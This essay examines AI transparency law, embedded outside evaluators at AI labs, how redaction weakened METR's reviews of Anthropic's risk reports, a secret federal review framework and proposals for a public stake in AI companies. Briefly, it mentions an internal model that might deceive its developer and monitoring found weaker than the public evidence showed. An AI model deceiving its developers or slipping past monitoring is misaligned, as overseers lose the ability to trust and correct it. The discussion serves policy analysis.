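xAI sued California in December 2025, in *xAI v. Bonta*. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the law would expose them. This preliminary ruling left AB 2013 in force but did not settle whether it is constitutional.

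### When disclosure takes property

xAI's claim about compensation depends largely on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the 1984 case about pesticide data. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property in this sense, so the government may have to pay if it publishes one. The outcome depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it gave its data to the EPA. The law on this had changed twice.

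| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | no promise of secrecy | no |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | the EPA could use and disclose much of the data | no |

After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms in advance. Handing over its data was a condition of selling the pesticide in the United States, and it could keep the data secret by not selling there. The Court also decided that even a company with a valid claim could not block disclosure and had to seek compensation afterwards.

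SB 53 is fairly safe from such a claim, because companies may redact their trade secrets from everything they publish under it. The confidential reports are more vulnerable to one. If a later legislature decided to publish old reports about internal models, companies could argue that they had relied on secrecy when they submitted them, as Monsanto had when it submitted data between 1972 and 1978. A state that might want to publish information later should therefore say so before collecting it.

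AB 2013 is more open to challenge because it covers models that companies trained before it passed. Those companies could not have planned around the law, and they never gave California their data voluntarily. Two later cases support their position. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients for the state, which could then publish them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute over raisins, the Supreme Court held that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return.

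A court would then have to decide whether a chatbot is more like raisins or a pesticide. California could argue that a frontier model, like a pesticide, is a hazardous product whose seller should expect to disclose safety data. That argument is stronger for the results of a virus test than for a list of websites used in training. But xAI still has to show that a general description of its data would reveal something valuable. Rivals would learn nothing from seeing "public web pages" listed as a source, but they might learn something from the name of an obscure dataset that xAI had bought.

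### Who controls an evaluator's report

AI companies now offer a partial alternative to publication, in which outside evaluators work inside the company, see confidential material and publish their conclusions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

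Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) adds that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after their public promises. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

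The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone from being embedded at one laboratory while working at another. The fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who learns of a more efficient training method cannot forget it. But few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models, so such a ban would make good evaluators scarcer and more dependent on one company.

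Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

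The dispute is hard to settle because the same fact can be a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, knowing how much computing power was used to develop a model helps evaluators judge how quickly its abilities may grow, but also helps rivals plan their next models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing power and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish for commercial reasons.

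In that announcement, on 15 October, Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. The team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its evaluators. METR would so work with both companies, though not necessarily through the same people. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that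 its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and keeps editorial control of its report, but it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted copy will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So if Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its developer, it could tell that committee but not the public. California's law also keeps assessments of internal models confidential.

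Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions to tell readers about the limits on its work "meta-transparency" rights.

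On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. An evaluator's right to describe such limits lets readers tell a reassuring result from an unfinished investigation, even though the limits remain.

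### What redaction did to METR's conclusions

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a reader loses when an evaluator can publish its conclusion but not the evidence. Anthropic writes a risk report for its own use and publishes a redacted version. In August 2026 the company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low.

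In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

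Members of the public who read only Anthropic's version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Reading more carefully would not have helped, because the examples that mattered were missing. METR could warn them that the full evidence was worse, but they could not judge by how much.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither. METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

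That is a commercial reason, but it is also the safety argument about racing, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Redaction is especially harmful when the evidence is this ambiguous. Readers could reasonably rely on METR's summary if the evidence pointed clearly one way, but where experts could disagree, other experts need to see the evidence itself.

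One difference between the public and private versions has become known. In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of 2. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, at which a year's research would take only about three days longer than at a factor of 2. The public statement was accurate but suggested a comfortable margin that the private figures did not support.

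Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Evaluators can also find errors that have nothing to do with secrecy. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

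These reviews are more useful than the bare redaction notices that SB 53 requires. Readers learn from a notice that a company has removed trade secrets, but METR could also tell them whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR could do this only because its contract allowed it, and no law guarantees evaluators that right in California.

### The government's unpublished tests

The US government has asked companies to submit to a review of frontier models before release, under a framework that it keeps secret from almost everyone else. Officials finished the framework on 1 August 2026 and previewed it to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they generally left out smaller companies and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish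 the framework.

Some secrecy about tests is justified. If the exact questions were public, a company could train its model to answer them harmlessly without making it any safer, and a hostile state could learn which weapons most worry American officials. But neither danger justifies hiding the basic rules. The large companies most likely to face a review attended the preview, so secrecy mainly disadvantages outsiders who would judge the government's decisions and smaller competitors that may need to prepare for a review.

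The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Exemptions cover classified information and companies' confidential business information. In September the government produced 132 pages, almost all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, argued that terms known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and avoidable mistakes.

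The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy can still ask the court to intervene. A judge in such a case can read the withheld records in private and order the government to release anything that no exemption covers. SB 53 gives the public no comparable way to challenge a company's redactions.

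The government is also asking companies to accept outside review. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

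## The claim that the public is owed a stake in AI

Disclosure laws give the public some information about frontier AI, but no share of the profits and no vote on how companies develop it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman all suggested that the public should own part of the industry. A public stake is the public's claim to a share of a technology's ownership, proceeds or control. Supporters argue that the public supplied the training data, paid for the underlying research and bears the risks, and that some developers promised to serve humanity. These arguments support different rights, whether to information, money, a vote or use of the technology.

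### The public supplied the data

AI companies trained their models on other people's books, songs, photographs and conversations. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, traces AI to "the collective knowledge of humanity". *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the senator's bill, quotes Altman saying much the same.

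One objection is that creators, not the public, supplied the data. A novelist whose book helped train a model may deserve payment, but it is hard to see why her neighbour does. One reply is that much of the material has no single author to pay. Thousands of people edit Wikipedia, and a forum post is worth almost nothing on its own. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from RadicalxChange, a group that designs new forms of ownership, proposes one stake for people whose work trained the models and another for society as a whole. It defends the second mainly on grounds other than who supplied the data.

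The data argument therefore supports paying contributors, many of whom live outside the country that would pay a national dividend. It also supports a right to know which works a company used, because authors can't claim payment without that information. It gives little support for a vote, since suppliers don't normally get one in the companies they supply.

### The public paid for the research

Governments funded university research on neural networks for decades before it made money, although Google researchers designed the Transformer. *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* (Palmer, 2026) covers the wider returns from US research spending.

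Critics answer that every industry relies on public inputs. A bakery uses public roads and hires people from public schools, yet few people think it owes the public a stake. They add that private investors paid for the computing power used to turn published ideas into frontier models, and risked losing their money.

Taxes already give the public a share of profits. If an American company makes $100 of taxable profit, the federal government takes $21. A 5 percent shareholder would be entitled to $3.95 of the remaining $79, so on profits alone a 5 percent stake resembles a tax increase of about four percentage points. Supporters of a stake can reply that a young company may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars while reporting no taxable profit, and that a shareholder gains as its value rises. Trammell and Ho (2026) add in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a public fund would keep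 receiving dividends if the company moved abroad.

The argument that AI companies owe the public a stake because they benefited from public research is too broad, since nearly every company would then owe one. The argument is stronger when the government attaches conditions to specific research funding, as it does under the Bayh-Dole Act.

### The Bayh-Dole Act

Before 1980 the US government kept many of the patents on inventions it had funded, and companies used few of them. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other non-profits and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal research money. President Reagan extended the policy to large companies in 1983. The government can use the inventions free of charge for its own purposes.

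The federal government also keeps a "march-in" right to make the owner license the invention to others on reasonable terms. An agency can use this right if the owner is not bringing the invention into practical use, or if people's health or safety needs are going unmet. It can also do so if public-use requirements in federal regulations are not being met, or if a rule that favours American manufacturing is broken.

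By the end of 2024 no agency had used march-in rights. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had rejected several petitions to use them. In 2004 it rejected one over Abbott's fivefold increase in the price of its HIV drug Norvir, saying that march-in was not a suitable way to control prices. In 2010 it refused to act on a shortage of Fabrazyme, a drug for a rare disease, because another manufacturer could not have won approval in time to help. In 2023 it refused a petition over Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that cost far more in the United States than in other rich countries. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use march-in against Harvard University during the Trump administration's wider dispute with the university.

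The right may have encouraged some owners to license their inventions voluntarily, but any such effect is hard to measure. In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, Allen (2026) defends the Act against proposals to run federal research like a government venture fund. *Rethinking the Bayh–Dole Act* (2026), published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in December, discusses how best to reform the system that determines who profits from such research.

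The Bayh-Dole Act gives the public little claim on today's frontier models. It covers inventions made with federal money, so it does not reach a model a company trained at its own expense, even if the engineers learned from publicly funded papers. Its march-in power lets the government force an owner to license a patent, but not to hand over weights or trade secrets. The argument from public research funding therefore supports a right to read and use what the public funded, but not a right to shares in AI companies. A government could still ask for more when it gives those companies new grants, land or computing power.

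### The public bears the risk

People who never use a frontier model can still lose their jobs to one or be harmed by a cyberattack it made possible. This is the best argument for giving the public a right to information and a vote, because people cannot avoid the risk by refusing to buy the product. But chemical plants also endanger their neighbours, and governments respond by regulating the plants and holding their owners liable, not by taking shares in them. Citizens can have that vote by electing the people who write the rules.

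The argument for giving the public a financial stake depends on the type of harm. If AI replaces many workers, AI companies will probably become more valuable, so a public dividend would rise as wages fell. But if a model causes a disaster, its developer's shares may collapse just when the victims need compensation. An equal payment to everyone also does little for the people who suffer most. Liability and insurance suit disasters better.

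### Some developers promised to serve humanity

OpenAI began as a non-profit that was meant to benefit everyone, although its founders privately agreed that it need not share its science. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) still describes the goal as "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone", which could mean a dividend, a cure for a disease or a free chatbot. An argument based on such promises gives the public a claim only to what a particular developer promised, and no claim against companies that promised nothing.

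Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose, but state attorneys general can. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation, which left its non-profit foundation in control and with about 26 percent of the shares. The foundation must use that wealth for its charitable mission, but its directors decide how to do so, rather than the public.

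OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty. A government that owned 5 percent would qualify, so a public stake could make the duty easier to enforce.

### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Public's share | Main terms | Status in early December |
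|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April | unspecified | a national fund that invests in AI companies and the wider economy | discussion paper |
| Sanders bill, June | 50% | a one-time tax paid in shares; voting rights; 5% of the fund's value paid out each year | introduced, not passed |
| Anthropic, June | unspecified | personal investment accounts that could hold AI shares | policy paper |
| OpenAI, July | 5% of each leading company | a fund modelled on Alaska's | no agreement announced |

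Sanders's bill would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress, would vote the public's shares. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. They would have a serious grievance, because someone who invested $1,000 would be left with about $500. Roll Call (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, but they would have to reintroduce the bill, and President Trump could veto it.

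Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* that Trump has spoken warmly of "a partnership with the American public". They also report that Altman told Sanders he wanted the public to own shares but could not support 50 percent. The 5 percent plan emerged weeks later. Quartz (2026) reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic would each have to contribute too, that it was unclear whether any would agree, and that the plan might need an act of Congress.

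Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent unemployment, it proposes letting existing savings accounts hold stakes in AI companies. It lists national funds and other ways of sharing equity as options only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Amodei also suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

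The companies may have other motives for offering shares. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that they want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI called the 5 percent plan a "political move" in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

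The comparison with Alaska also has a weakness. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies differ greatly from the industries behind most national funds. Alaska owns much of the land from which companies pump its oil, so it collects payment for something it already owns, whereas whether the public owns any part of AI is the question in dispute.

### What 5 percent would be worth

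Suppose the US government owns 5 percent of a company worth $1 trillion and the country has 340 million residents. The holding is worth $50 billion, or about $147 per resident. The government could sell the shares and pay each resident that amount once.

If the government keeps the shares and passes on only the dividends, the payments are much smaller. A company that distributed 2 percent of its value each year would pay the government $1 billion, or $2.94 per resident. One that reinvested all its profits would pay nothing, however quickly its value rose. The residents would still own an asset worth $147 each, but they could not spend it. The government would keep its votes and preserve the holding for later generations.

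Sanders promises more than $1,000 a year because his fund would be 140 times as large, at $7 trillion, and would pay out 5 percent of its value each year even if the companies paid no dividends. In that case, the fund would have to sell 5 percent of its shares every year. Its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years, reducing its voting power.

A government could instead give the shares to individuals. Trammell and Ho explain that this gives citizens more direct control than a national fund, because they can vote the shares themselves. RadicalxChange warns against it, citing 1990s Russia, where well-connected buyers quickly acquired the shares that ordinary people had received. Restricting sales would reduce that danger but make it harder for families to use the money when they needed it.

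### Data payments, public AI and compulsory licences

Payments for data would go only to the people who contributed it. In 2021 an internal Anthropic memo, later an exhibit in a copyright lawsuit, proposed giving contributors a share of the profits from models trained on their data. RadicalxChange writes that no AI company has done this. A company that paid would be at a disadvantage while its rivals trained on the same material for free, and creators risk breaking antitrust law if they bargain together. RadicalxChange therefore wants an exemption like the one Congress gave farm cooperatives in 1922. The Trump administration has also urged Congress to let rights holders negotiate as a group.

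Calculating the value of every document would be very expensive. RadicalxChange describes a cheaper method by the economist Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez, which would divide the money according to the proportions in which a developer mixed its data sources. The measured relationship between data and performance would determine the total. Developers usually keep the proportions and this relationship secret, so they would have to disclose both, at least to an auditor.

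Paying for data can also discourage people from sharing it. Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist, points out that a market in information relies on excluding people who don't pay, while projects such as Wikipedia let anyone copy. But he thinks AI companies might gain from stricter rules. In his invented example, a laboratory pays $3 billion for data but keeps $5 billion in contracts that it would have lost to a rival's copy of its model.

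Publicly run AI would give people a right to use the technology. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that open weights alone are not enough, because most people cannot afford to run or adapt a large model. It calls for public money for computing and maintenance, and for institutions that answer to the public. Sweden, for example, trained GPT-SW3 for Swedish and other Nordic languages.

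Critics expect public AI to be slow, inefficient and open to capture by special interests. Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions produced GPS and the internet, and that governments could also fund non-profits. But they also report that in May 2025 people were downloading one of Meta's Llama models about six million times a month, compared with 29,000 for a model in the non-profit OLMo series.

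Compulsory licences would let competitors use technology a company has already developed. The 1956 decree required Bell to license its patents, but AI developers protect much of their work as trade secrets, so an effective licence would have to include weights or training methods. That would give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

RadicalxChange describes a related scheme called partial common ownership. A developer names a price for its model, pays a regular fee based on that price, and must sell the model at that price to any eligible buyer. At a hypothetical annual fee of 3 percent, a developer whose model was worth $10 billion would pay $300 million a year if it named that price. It could halve the fee by naming $5 billion, but might then lose the model for half its value. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer. RadicalxChange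 concedes that the highest bidder for an AI model may be whoever would exploit it most aggressively, and would limit bidding to operators that had passed a safety review.

### When the public profits from a secret

Shareholders gain when their company keeps a valuable secret. Suppose that publishing a secret training method would cut the company's value from $1 trillion to $900 billion. A public fund that held 5 percent of the company would lose $5 billion, or about $15 per resident, and one that held 50 percent would lose about $147 per resident. Publication might benefit the public by more than that, for instance by making products cheaper, but those benefits would be harder to measure than the fund's loss.

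A fund that owned part of every leading company would have less reason to protect the secrets those companies keep from one another, since one company's loss would partly be another's gain. It would still lose money if foreign rivals used a published method, or if an alarming test result drove customers away from AI altogether.

Officials would face the same temptation. Axios pointed out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of the company's models. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* described such a government as the company's "chief salesperson", and recalled that Lutnick had called other technology leaders after the United States took a stake in Intel in 2025. The Atomic Energy Commission is a precedent. It once owned the country's fissionable material,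 and it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974.

A 21 percent tax on profits also gives the government an interest in the industry's success, and a larger one than a 5 percent stake would. But the tax applies to every profitable company, so the revenue depends less on any one company's secrets.

Owning shares in a company does not guarantee that the public learns more about it. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government's stakes in private companies do not appear in public securities filings. It also found that the government had dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms attached to an earlier grant to Intel. Sanders's bill would give the government seats on company boards, but directors must normally keep what they learn confidential. The fund's commissioners would have to promote both public safety and the fund's solvency, and these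 duties would conflict if they learned of a damaging test result.

Congress could reduce the conflict by setting disclosure rules in a separate law and leaving enforcement to an agency that has no role in managing the shares, but voters would still have a financial interest in the companies' profits. Participants in the discussion behind RadicalxChange's essay worried that a public paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies use it. Few people would change their minds for $2.94 a year, but a family of four receiving more than $4,000 a year from Sanders's fund might.
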